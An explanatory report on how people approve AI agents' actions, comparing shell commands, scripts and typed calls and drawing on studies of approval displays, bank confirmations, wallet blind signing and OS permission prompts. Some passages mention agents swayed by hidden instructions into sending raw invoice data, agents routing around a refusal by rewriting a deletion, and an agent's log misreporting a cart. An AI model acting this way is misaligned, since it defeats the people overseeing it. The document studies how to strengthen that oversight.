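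Some companies will want to keep their stored policies so that one change applies everywhere. The request can show the rule beside the identifier, as in "rp-7f3a: keeps backups for 30 hours". Showing the policy's name instead could mislead, since someone may have named it "Monthly" and later edited the rule. The software should look up the rule rather than let the agent describe it, and should check that the rule hasn't changed between the approval and the deletion. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, in which an approval covers only the exact arguments the person reviewed.

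The new version of the call makes harmful and harmless requests look different, but that doesn't guarantee that a busy person will notice.

### Four displays of the same actions

Hossain and colleagues measured how much people gain from seeing more information about an action. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice requests, each person judged 12 more, six of them harmful, for 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a workflow with up to 12 steps.

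One group saw a short description of the action, much like an ordinary approval request. A second group saw that description and the exact arguments. A third group saw the arguments, the user's original instructions about what the agent was allowed to do, and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The last group saw the same facts as the third, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the action's effects.

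| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 1.26 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 1.45 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 1.60 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
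| Linked statement of consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 1.77 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The d′ values follow from the counts. With exact arguments, for example, people refused 56.7% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so d′ = z(0.567) − z(0.10) = 1.45.

The group with the linked statement caught 76% of harmful requests, compared with 45% for the group with the short description. Part of this 31-point improvement came from a greater readiness to refuse. The linked-statement group refused 14.2% of harmless requests. If the short-description group had refused harmless requests at the same rate, without getting better at telling them from harmful ones, it would have caught about 57% of harmful requests. So roughly 12 of the 31 points came from readiness to refuse, and the other 19 from being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

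Showing the exact arguments helped, but people still approved 43% of the harmful requests. Two-thirds of these requests were cumulative violations, which people can't detect from the arguments alone, such as sending the auditor raw invoice rows in `report.csv`. The other third were local violations, which are visible in the call itself.

In the invoice example, the linked display first quoted the user's instruction to send only summary totals. Just above the buttons, it showed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if the action ran. The two steps behind this statement stood out in the log, and the approver could open them. The display did not label the action a violation, so the approver still had to compare the statement with the instruction.

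With the linked statement, people approved fewer cumulative violations (22 of 80, against 29 of 80 with the plain log) and fewer local ones (7 of 40, against 10 of 40). When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

The study was small, and its analysis was not preregistered. The linked statement reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjustment for differences between people and scenarios. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have had no effect. The rise in d′ from 1.26 to 1.77 is also uncertain. Even if all the decisions were independent, its margin of error would be about 0.54 either way, slightly more than the rise itself.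 There is a stronger case for showing more information than for arranging it in any particular way.

The linked display took twice as long to judge as the short description, and the volunteers rated the work as more demanding (43.0 against 27.3 on a standard workload scale). The volunteers were also looking for harm, and people at work may have less patience for long displays.

The statements of consequences in the study were also correct. In practice, software has to produce them by tracking which files came from which data, and it will sometimes fail. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor on 120 points in a workflow where the next action was a violation. It recognised 107 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. An approver who had learned to trust the monitor's statements might be less likely to notice the violations it missed.

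The same monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it did, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs rather than 52, and another in 7 rather than 58. Each agent also finished four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. To block actions this way, the monitor needs structured information about what each call reads, writes and sends, which is easier to get from typed calls than from arbitrary scripts.

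None of the four groups reviewed scripts or shell commands, so the study doesn't show whether typed calls are safer to approve than either of those. It does suggest that people who see only a typed call will miss a good deal of harm, even when they are looking for it.

### Confirming an account number

Banks have long relied on people checking displayed values. In a common arrangement, a customer enters a payment on a computer, and the bank sends a text message with the amount, the recipient's account number and a code. The customer is supposed to check the details before entering the code on the website. If criminals have taken over the computer and changed the payment, the message shows the altered account number.

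*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on how well such checks protect customers. Participants acted as customers of a simulated bank at Queensland University of Technology, and the researchers secretly altered some of their payments. When the alteration changed at least half of the account number, 21% of the altered payments went through. When it changed one digit out of eight, 61% went through, according to *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010).

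Everyone who completed a payment had to open the message to get the code, but they could copy the code without reading the account number. Similarly, a person can finish approving an agent's request by clicking "Allow" without reading the arguments. The participants had no money of their own at risk, according to the university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), so real customers may be more careful. The published figures also don't show how often people rejected unaltered payments.

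People make this kind of mistake even when their only task is to compare two values. The messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp let two users compare a 60-digit number, the key fingerprint, to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) showed each of 162 people 20 pairs of such numbers side by side. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four were near-matches that differed in one group of five digits.

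| Length | Near-matches accepted | Identical pairs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% | 3.46 |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% | 2.42 |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% | 2.22 |

People were worse at noticing a difference when the numbers were longer, but they hardly ever rejected a true match. The average combines two very different groups. Of the 54 people who compared 60-digit numbers, 21 caught all four near-matches and 17 caught none. Many of those 17 probably checked only part of each number. Turner and colleagues put the difference just after the midpoint because earlier research suggested that people look least carefully there, and a clever attacker would put it there too. Differences elsewhere might be easier to spot.

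Approvers often have a harder task than the participants, who had both numbers in front of them. Someone approving an agent's payment may see only one account number and have to remember or look up the other. Policy identifiers such as rp-7f3a and rp-7f3e are easy enough to tell apart side by side, but few people will remember which one they wanted.

The comparison can be left to a computer. Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the customer's phone photograph the payment on the screen and compare it with the bank's message. In their trial, the phone converted the photograph into usable text in 49 of 60 attempts. An agent's software usually has both values already, so it doesn't need a camera. It could check the recipient against the user's saved contacts and show "Northgate Supplies, paid 14 times before" or "New account, not in your contacts". The approver would then only have to decide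 whether to pay that supplier.

### Judging a generated query

Many tools now turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, and leave the user to check it. Software can't compare the query with what the user meant in the way that it can compare two account numbers.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a tool in which the language model GPT-4o wrote queries that they could inspect and edit, and the other half wrote their own. Everyone answered the same 12 questions, with hints about which parts of the database to use. The people with the tool took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote queries by hand.

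With ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Excluding one session in which the tool kept timing out also narrows it from 18 points to 14. A bigger worry than the number of failures is that most of the wrong queries ran normally and produced a plausible table. Participants' favourable remarks while working didn't reliably predict a correct answer either. Someone approving an `email_customers` call has even less information, because the emails go out before anyone sees the result of the filter.

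The 46% is not a catch rate, since participants could rewrite the query as well as judge it. In an experiment closer to approval, *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018), 35 people without database expertise looked at up to seven candidate queries for each question and had to pick the correct one or decide that none was correct. They were right 78.4% of the time when each query came with a description in words and the relevant table cells highlighted. People who saw only the formal query couldn't pick out the correct ones.

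Such aids may help less with complex queries. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports an experiment in which 26 people tried to find and repair errors in generated queries. It also reports that existing aids had clear limitations when the queries were complex.

A developer can often avoid the problem by replacing the query with separate fields:

```
email_customers(countries=["DE", "AT"], consented_only=true)
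```

The agent can no longer group the conditions wrongly, and the approver can check each one without knowing SQL. But the function can select customers only in ways that its developer foresaw. That loss of flexibility seems acceptable for an action that emails thousands of people. A tool for exploring data probably needs free-form queries, and its developer can make it read-only.

### Blind signing

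Cryptocurrency users have the same trouble with typed calls, and more to lose. A wallet is a program or device that holds the secret key to someone's funds. The owner signs a request with the key to make a payment or to let an application spend on their behalf, and nobody can reverse the transaction. Blind signing means approving such a request without being able to read what it does, often because the wallet shows only encoded data.

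In 2025 thieves tricked Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, into signing a malicious transaction in this way. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, puts the loss at about $1.5 billion, and Index.vn at $1.4 billion. An exchange's staff presumably understand transactions better than most wallet owners, but that knowledge is little help when nobody can read the request.

Many wallet requests now contain typed data, with named fields much like the arguments of an agent's call. The fields alone don't make a request clear. Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 wallet users in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*. Of these users, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at the expiry date. The users found function names hardest to understand.

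Qin and Duan then compared an ordinary wallet display with one that added a plain summary, highlighted the important fields and gave each request a colour-coded risk level. Two of the six requests were clearly harmful. The share of people who signed a request giving an application unlimited access to their tokens fell from 36.5% with the ordinary display to 9.8% with the fuller one, and the share who signed a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. People also became more willing to sign the two low-risk requests, so the improvement didn't come only from greater caution. Counting the two high-risk requests as harmful and the two low-risk ones as harmless gives a d′ of 0.64 for the ordinary display and 2.33 for the fuller one.

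Those figures warrant some caution. The paper reports 64 people in each group, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and it doesn't explain the difference. The risk level may also account for much of the effect, since participants mentioned it more than any other feature. Someone who refuses a request because it has a red label, without understanding it, will also approve a harmful one that the software has labelled green. The display in the study by Hossain and colleagues had no such rating, which may be one reason its effect was smaller.

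Wallet makers have been developing a common format for readable requests. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) explains that typed fields aren't enough because developers choose function names for other developers, and the same whole number could be an amount, a date or a percentage. A token that counts in millionths, for example, records a payment of 2.5 tokens as 2500000. Under ERC-7730, an application's developer writes a file that specifies how wallets should display each function. For a transfer, the file might contain the template "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet fills in the amount in the token's normal units and can replace the recipient's address with a trusted name.

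The wallet maker Ledger started the format. According to Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026), the company transferred control in May 2026 to the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The format is still a draft. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* describes how hard it is to extend the format to millions of programs and dozens of wallets. Many requests will therefore remain unreadable for some time.

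A readable request can also be misleading if its description is false. Ledger's documentation warns that a malicious program can publish misleading function names and types. It could publish a misleading template just as easily, so a wallet needs some reason to trust the source. ERC-7730 requires the wallet to check that a description file applies to the program in the request. This stops a description of one program from appearing beside a call to another, but it doesn't prove that the description is true. Agents' tools have the same problem when an unknown server supplies the hints for its own functions.

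Developers of those tools could borrow the idea of a template that someone writes once and software fills in, instead of having the agent write a new description each time. For the redesigned backup call, the template might be "Delete {count} backups older than {older_than_days} days from {location}". For the original call, the software would have to look up the policy and insert "30 hours". If it inserted only the arguments, the approver would see "Delete backups in /backups under policy rp-7f3a", which is as opaque as the call itself.

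## What operating-system permission prompts show about asking for approval

Operating systems prompted people to approve actions long before agents did, and researchers have studied how people respond. Most of these prompts name a program, or a resource it requests, but don't describe what the program will do.

### How an elevation prompt works

An elevation prompt appears when a program needs administrator rights, which let it change settings and files that affect the whole computer. In Windows this feature is User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista. Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi, in *User Account Control* (2008), describes how it works:

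1. When an administrator logs in, Windows creates two security tokens, which are records of what that person's programs may do. One carries ordinary rights and the other full administrator rights. Programs normally get the ordinary one.
2. When a program needs more, Windows switches to a "secure desktop", a protected screen that malicious software can't imitate.
3. An administrator clicks to approve. Someone with a standard account has to enter an administrator's password or other credentials.

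If the person agrees, the program runs with full rights until it closes. In recent versions of Windows, the prompt shows the program's name, its publisher if Windows can verify one, and where the file came from.

On Linux and macOS, command-line users put `sudo` in front of a command to run it with administrator rights. `sudo` asks for a password and then usually accepts further commands for several minutes without asking again. Its prompt normally shows little more than the user's name. Someone who has just typed the command knows what it is, but when a script calls `sudo` partway through, the user may see a password request without the command. Outside the command line, macOS shows a dialog with the program's name and a message that it wants to make changes, and the user approves with a password or fingerprint.

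In all three, the user decides whether a program may run with administrator rights without seeing what it will do with them. The prompt would look the same whether a printer company's installer was adding a driver or turning off the firewall. The operating system often can't be much more specific, because it has the program's file and signature but no list of what the program will do. The publisher's name is still useful, since someone who trusts the company can reasonably trust its installer.

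An agent's request to "allow Bash" has the same fault, and a reputable publisher is no safeguard here because Bash runs whatever commands the agent gives it. If the agent in the backup example asked only to use Bash, the approver would see the same request for the faulty `find` command as for the corrected one. Permission to run the Python interpreter is just as broad, because it covers the script that confuses hours with days and any script the agent writes later.

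### How Windows users answered

*Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* (Motiee, 2011) reports a study of 45 Windows Vista and Windows 7 users, which Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov had published in 2010. It combined user testing with interviews about how people used their accounts and answered User Account Control (UAC) prompts. The study found that 69% of participants did not use and respond to the prompts correctly. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the risks of doing so or the benefits of an account with fewer rights.

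Microsoft had much larger numbers, from customers who let it collect data on how they used Windows:

| | Early Vista | Vista with Service Pack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because most prompts presumably came from harmless programs, and someone who judged every prompt correctly would also have approved nearly all of them.

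A laboratory study at Microsoft is better evidence for this worry. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some didn't remember seeing one. Many prompts also made people repeat a decision they had already made. For example, someone who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to answer the browser's security warning and then a UAC prompt.

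For Windows 7, Microsoft cut the number of prompts and redesigned the rest. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows would by default no longer prompt users when they changed Windows settings themselves, but would still prompt them when other programs tried to change the computer. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* adds that administrators could choose how often to receive prompts. Before the release, a Microsoft executive promised 29% fewer prompts, Computerworld reported.

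When Microsoft tested new designs for the dialog, 83% of participants could say specifically why it had appeared, up from 13%. However, Fathi doesn't give the number of participants or say whether they refused more harmful programs. Someone can know that a dialog appeared because an installer needs permission to change the computer without knowing what the installer will change.

Motiee also asked 48 people about 13 items that a prompt could include. The items they found most understandable and useful included the program's name and origin, the result of a virus scan, and the changes the program would make. So users wanted to know what the program would change, though this doesn't prove that knowing it would improve their decisions.

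### Android permissions

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this list by surveying 308 Android users through advertisements inside apps and watching 25 others install apps on their own phones. They told these 25 that the study was about choosing apps, not about security.

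About 17% of the survey's respondents said they had looked at the list of permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge in person, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. Three of the 10 who knew about it but didn't look said they had stopped reading it. About 90% of apps asked for at least one permission, so the list seldom distinguished one app from another.

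Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 respondents answered all three of their multiple-choice questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice. But some of the mistakes were serious. For a permission to make phone calls, 35% of respondents correctly chose "place phone calls", and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Android listed this permission under the heading "Services that cost you money", which was in much larger type than the permission itself.

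The researchers also asked the people they watched whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Four had chosen an app that could, and only one of them said so. Of the 21 whose apps couldn't, 11 said they could. These people had the full list of permissions in front of them but didn't know that sending texts needed its own permission, so they guessed that "Phone calls" or "Network communication" covered it. An approver looking at the typed call `share_file` has the same difficulty, because the call doesn't show whether the recipient can also edit the file.

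People who rejected an app because of its permissions didn't always understand what permissions meant. Five of the 25 participants could describe a time they had decided against an app for this reason, but two of those five did very badly when asked to explain permissions.

Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings name risks rather than resources. Instead of "full Internet access", for instance, a warning might tell users that the app could use up their data allowance. This is again the distinction between mechanism and consequence, but one permission can have dozens of possible consequences, so it is hard to choose which to name. An app that can also read the user's contacts could send them to a stranger over the same connection, which matters more to most people than the phone bill.

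Android now makes many of these requests when an app first needs access to, for example, the camera or the user's location, so the 2011 figures don't describe current phones.

### How attention falls with repetition

Habituation is hard to observe directly because someone who clicks "Allow" at once may have read the request quickly or not at all. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduces in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

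The researchers also tried polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time. People habituated to these much more slowly, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer study that followed people over five days with brain imaging and eye tracking. Their attention to warnings recovered somewhat from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers as finding that four variations in appearance were enough to sustain attention.

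Less brain activity at a familiar sight doesn't by itself mean that someone will make a bad decision, but a field experiment measured how people behaved. Temple University (2017) describes how participants downloaded a series of Android apps whose permission warnings the researchers had altered. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found that people heeded the warnings much less often over the three weeks. With polymorphic warnings the decline was slower, and people still heeded them at a high rate at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) puts the benefit at "20 percent more of the time". The experiment shows that a warning's appearance affects what people do, but not whether they got better at recognising risky apps or simply refused more of everything.

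Having a different command in each request may not be enough to keep people reading an agent's requests. People can get used to the frame around the command and stop reading what is inside it, as another experiment found.

### Designs that force attention to one field

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways of drawing people's eyes to the most important field in a dialog. In one experiment, 2,277 people believed they were being paid to review online games. One game's website appeared to need new software from Microsoft, and a dialog that looked like part of Windows asked for permission to install it. Each person saw only one dialog, which listed the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

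Another experiment, with 573 people, used the same cover story, but the game asked for permission to store either a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. Some of the results appear below. The d′ values follow from the counts, with refusal of the suspicious request as a catch and refusal of the harmless one as a false block:

| Dialog | Suspicious request approved | Harmless request approved | d′ |
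|---|---|---|---|
| Software, plain | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) | 0.06 |
| Software, publisher in yellow on black | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) | 0.64 |
| Software, moving highlight and 5-second delay | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) | 0.73 |
| Software, user retypes the publisher's name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) | 0.70 |
| File access, plain | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) | 0.17 |
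| File access, moving highlight and 10-second delay | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) | 0.16 |

With the plain software dialog, the publisher's name made almost no difference to whether people installed the software. A highlight that moved from the "install" button to the publisher's name roughly halved installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected installations from the real one.

The ten-second delay for file access shows the risk of judging a design by its catch rate. The delay cut approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 19%, but it cut approvals of the harmless one almost as much. People were no better at telling the two requests apart, and many seem to have given up on the game. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

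Getting people to read the field didn't always stop them from installing the software. Of the 31 who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed it, 23 could pick out "Miicr0s0ft" from a list afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the odd name but installed the software anyway often explained that they had antivirus software and felt safe.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then studied the effect of many repetitions. They paid 872 people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. One field showed how many dialogs the person had dismissed so far, which they didn't need to know, and the only available answer was "Yes". Halfway through, that field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With the plain dialog, only 14% pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. The text in the field had been changing all along, so a changing command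 inside a familiar dialog may not hold an approver's attention either.

The yellow-on-black text had worked well on people seeing it for the first time, but after repetition it did hardly better than the plain dialog (15%). Designs that made people wait, move the mouse across the field or retype it before continuing did much better (44% to 74%), and retyping did best. Habituation also set in fast. People who had seen the plain dialog about 22 times noticed the instruction no more often than those who had seen it many more times.

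The task was artificial and involved no security decision, and people annoyed by a slow dialog had more reason to look for a way to avoid it. Still, this is the best evidence here that a design can keep working after heavy repetition. But moving the mouse across the field added three or four seconds even after people had learned to do it, which is tolerable before deleting backups but not before every file search.

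Such designs also need a field that helps the approver spot a mistake. An approver who has to retype `rp-7f3a` before the backup call runs will read it carefully but learn nothing about the 30 hours. If they instead had to type the number of files to be deleted, which the redesigned call provides, someone typing "88" might wonder why it wasn't 30. This is fairly easy to do with a typed call because its developer knows which value matters. Software would have trouble choosing what to highlight in a shell command, where the danger may lie in how `-o` groups two tests, or in a script, where it may lie in a multiplication.

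### Pressure on software makers

Elevation prompts had a purpose besides stopping harmful programs. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes UAC as an attempt to let more people work without administrator rights. Before Vista, many programs required those rights unnecessarily, for example because they saved their settings in a part of the system shared by all users. A prompt showed customers when a program required these rights, and they could complain to its maker. Slashdot's *Microsoft Designed UAC to Annoy Users* quotes David Cross, a Microsoft manager, who told a conference in 2008 that the company added UAC "to annoy users".

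Microsoft also maintained that UAC was not a security boundary, according to a hostile OSNews editorial. A security boundary is a barrier that its maker promises to fix whenever someone finds a way around it. On this view, it is not a failure that people approve nearly every prompt, because the prompts' main purpose was to change how developers wrote software.

The number of programs and tasks causing prompts did fall by 78%, an impressive drop even if some of it came from people installing less software as their computers aged. But prompts weren't the only reason programs needed fewer rights. Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that Vista also redirected many older programs' attempts to write in system areas to a private copy for each user, so the programs could run without administrator rights or a prompt. The pressure also had a drawback. If people learned from hundreds of pointless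 prompts to click without reading, the few that mattered were less likely to stop them.

Microsoft has since tried to strengthen the prompt with Administrator protection for Windows 11, announced in 2024. It runs an approved program under a separate, hidden administrator account instead of giving the user's own account more rights. The user confirms with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and Microsoft does intend this to be a security boundary. It released the feature in an optional update in October 2025 but had withdrawn it by December because of a compatibility problem. The design makes it harder for a program to get administrator rights without the user's approval, but the user still approves the program as a whole rather than the specific changes it will make.

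Other companies' programs triggered most of Vista's prompts, so those companies had to change their software to get rid of the prompts. User annoyance may affect agents' makers differently, because the company that makes an agent usually writes its approval requests too. It can satisfy annoyed users by asking less often, even if the agent's actions are no safer.

### What carries over to agents

The main limitation of a Windows elevation prompt is that it can't show what an installer will do. Approval requests for agents don't have to share this limitation, because an agent proposes one action at a time, and its software often has the exact files, recipients and amounts before anything runs. A request that shows only "Bash" or the name of a function omits this information.

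Agents' approval requests lack some of the protections that older prompts have. A UAC prompt usually follows something the person has just done, such as opening an installer, so one that appears without such an action is suspicious. An agent's requests all arrive without any action by the approver, so their timing gives no such clue. Phone apps also have many users, and Felt and colleagues hoped that the few who understood permissions could warn the rest in reviews. A command that an agent wrote for one person's backups has no other users to review it.

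Agents also ask for approval more often. Half of Vista's early sessions contained a prompt, which Microsoft considered too many. In Anthropic's trial, some testers had already answered more than 50 requests when the dangerous one appeared. If anything, the evidence on habituation therefore probably applies more strongly to agents.

Refusal also works differently, because an installer that doesn't get administrator rights normally stops, while an agent can try to reach the same goal another way. If an approver refuses `rm -r old_backups`, the agent might write a Python script that deletes the same folder. Suppose the agent proposes the deletion in three forms, and the approver catches two harmful requests in three, like the average player of the browser game. If each decision were independent, the approver would refuse all three only 30% of the time. A real approver would probably be more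 alert after the first refusal, but would also have to recognise the deletion in a form that might be harder to read.

The same flexibility makes refusing less disruptive than it was in Vista, where clicking "Cancel" usually meant going without the program. A refusal works best if the approver names the outcome to avoid, such as "don't delete any backup from the last 30 days". A bare "No" doesn't show whether the approver objected to the deletion itself or just to the command the agent chose.

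## Adding a plain-language explanation to the request

Many approvers can't read a `find` expression or a Python function, so it can help a great deal to show a plain-language explanation next to the action, as it did for the people without database training who had to pick out correct queries. But an explanation helps only if it is true, and that depends largely on where it comes from.

### Three sources of explanation

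Software can look up an explanation in a program's documentation, ask a language model to read the action and write a new one, or display what the agent wrote about its own action.

explainshell is a web tool that looks up documentation. It splits a shell command into its parts and matches each argument to the relevant passage in the program's manual. Linux Pro Magazine's *Explainshell* reports that Idan Kamara wrote the tool, using 29,761 manual pages from Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The same option always gets the same text, so someone who finds a mistake in it has to correct it only once. Mistakes are possible, partly because a newer version of explainshell can use a language model to extract the options from the manuals.

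Documentation describes what a program does in general, not what one command will do on one computer. A careful approver who looked up `npm run analyze`, which sent data to an outside server in the browser game, would learn where to find the script but not what it does. The manual may also be for a different version of the program. For example, `sed -i` needs an extra value on a Mac but not on most Linux systems.

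Unlike a lookup, a language model that reads the whole action can describe how its parts work together, but it can also get this wrong. If the software gives the model only the text of the action, the model has no more information than the approver about what `$CUSTOMER` contains or which files are in the folder.

The agent has the most context, including the user's instruction and the results of its earlier steps, and only the agent can explain why it proposed this action. But an agent that makes a mistake in a command will usually describe what it meant the command to do rather than what it actually does. If hidden instructions have influenced the agent, as in the invoice example, they may have influenced its explanation too.

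An agent's account can also be wrong about what has already happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant who used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

For the three faulty backup actions, the sources would provide roughly this:

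| Source | Shell command | Script | Typed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What each option does, but not how `find` groups them | What `unlink` does, but not the agent's own function `cutoff` | What `delete_backups` does, but not what policy rp-7f3a keeps |
| A model reading afresh | The grouping, if it reads the command correctly | The wrong unit, if it checks the arithmetic and doesn't rely on the name `RETENTION_DAYS` | Nothing about the policy unless it can look it up |
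| The agent's account | Probably "older than 30 days", which is what it meant to write | Probably the same | The right figure if the agent has read the policy, and otherwise a guess |

### The backup command explained two ways

Here is the faulty command again:

```
find /backups -mtime +30 -name '*.gz' -o -name '*.dump' -delete
```

A lookup in the GNU manual would produce something like this, in shortened form:

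| Part | Explanation |
|---|---|
| `find /backups` | Search this folder and everything below it |
| `-mtime +30` | True if more than 30 whole days have passed since the file last changed |
| `-name '*.gz'` | True if the name ends in `.gz` |
| `-o` | Or; skip the second expression if the first is true |
| `-name '*.dump'` | True if the name ends in `.dump` |
| `-delete` | Delete the file |

The explanation of `-o` reveals the fault, because `find` never deletes a file that passes the first expression if the deletion is in the second. But the approver still has to work out where each expression begins and ends. No word in the command stands for the "and" between neighbouring tests, so a tool that explains the command word by word has no word under which to explain that "and" binds tighter than "or". An approver could read all six true explanations and still conclude that the command deletes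 old files of both kinds.

A model that read the same command might write either of these sentences:

> Deletes .gz and .dump backups that are more than 30 days old.

> Deletes every .dump file, however recent, and leaves all the .gz files alone.

The first sentence matches the user's instruction and hides the fault. The second is correct, and an approver who had never heard of `find` could use it to refuse the command. Both read equally well, so the approver can't tell from the wording which is correct.

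If the model also sees the user's instruction, it may be more likely to write the first sentence, because the instruction suggests what the command ought to do. It might be safer to give the model only the command and let the approver compare its description with the instruction. This guess needs testing, since the instruction could also help a model notice that something is wrong.

The rules of `find` are fixed, so software could avoid this uncertainty without a language model by adding parentheses to show which parts of the expression belong together. explainshell parses only the shell's syntax, which treats the whole expression as a list of words, so a developer would need to write a separate parser for `find`. Writing one for every program would be too much work, but it may be worth doing for the few that agents often use to delete or overwrite files.

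### How accurate generated explanations are

Before general language models became common, researchers built specialised systems to describe shell commands. *BashExplainer* (2022) fine-tunes a model that represents Bash commands, finds similar commands that already have descriptions, and uses them to generate a new description. Relying on similar commands can cause errors because one option can reverse a command's meaning. For example, `grep error` keeps the lines that contain "error", while `grep -v error` keeps all the others.

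In *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested BashExplainer alongside newer systems, including their own. Twenty-four professionals with more than five years of Bash experience rated descriptions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The sample contained 200 single-line commands and 100 scripts, but the raters judged general language models only on the scripts.

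| What it described | System | 3 or 4 for correctness | 4 for correctness | 3 or 4 for completeness | 3 or 4 for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line commands | BashExplainer | 55% | 18.5% | 56.5% | 62% |
| Single-line commands | Bash-Commenter | 79.5% | 54.5% | 82% | 89% |
| Scripts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 27% | 69% | 72% |
| Scripts | GPT-4.1 | 69% | 28% | 69% | 72% |
| Scripts | Bash-Commenter | 73% | 31% | 71% | 76% |

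The best system's descriptions of scripts got full marks for correctness less than a third of the time. GPT-4.1's descriptions got one of the two lowest correctness scores 31% of the time. Bash-Commenter did better than GPT-4.1 on scripts, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both date from early 2025. Newer models probably do better, but it is hard to know how much better because there seem to be no comparable human ratings of their descriptions of shell scripts. These figures are a reason to test the model in an approval step, but they don't estimate its error rate.

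The automatic scores in the paper are less useful. On single-line commands, GPT-4.1 scored 2.67% on BLEU-4, while Bash-Commenter scored 33.40%. BLEU-4 measures the phrases a description shares with a short reference text, so a longer description in different words gets a low score even if everything in it is true. The researchers had also trained Bash-Commenter on descriptions from the same collection as the reference texts.

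Expert review can remove many mistakes. To train their system on scripts, Yu and colleagues had language models write descriptions, which Bash experts then corrected. When five senior experts checked 500 of the training descriptions, including some for single-line commands, they approved 91.2% and found factual errors in 1.4%. An approver can't wait for experts to check the description of each new script, but a template for a typed call needs checking only once.

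### Wrong options and missing effects

An approver can survive some mistakes in an explanation better than others. Take the command that was meant to remove one customer's details from a folder of exported data:

```
cd /srv/exports; grep -l "$CUSTOMER" *.csv | xargs rm > removed.txt
```

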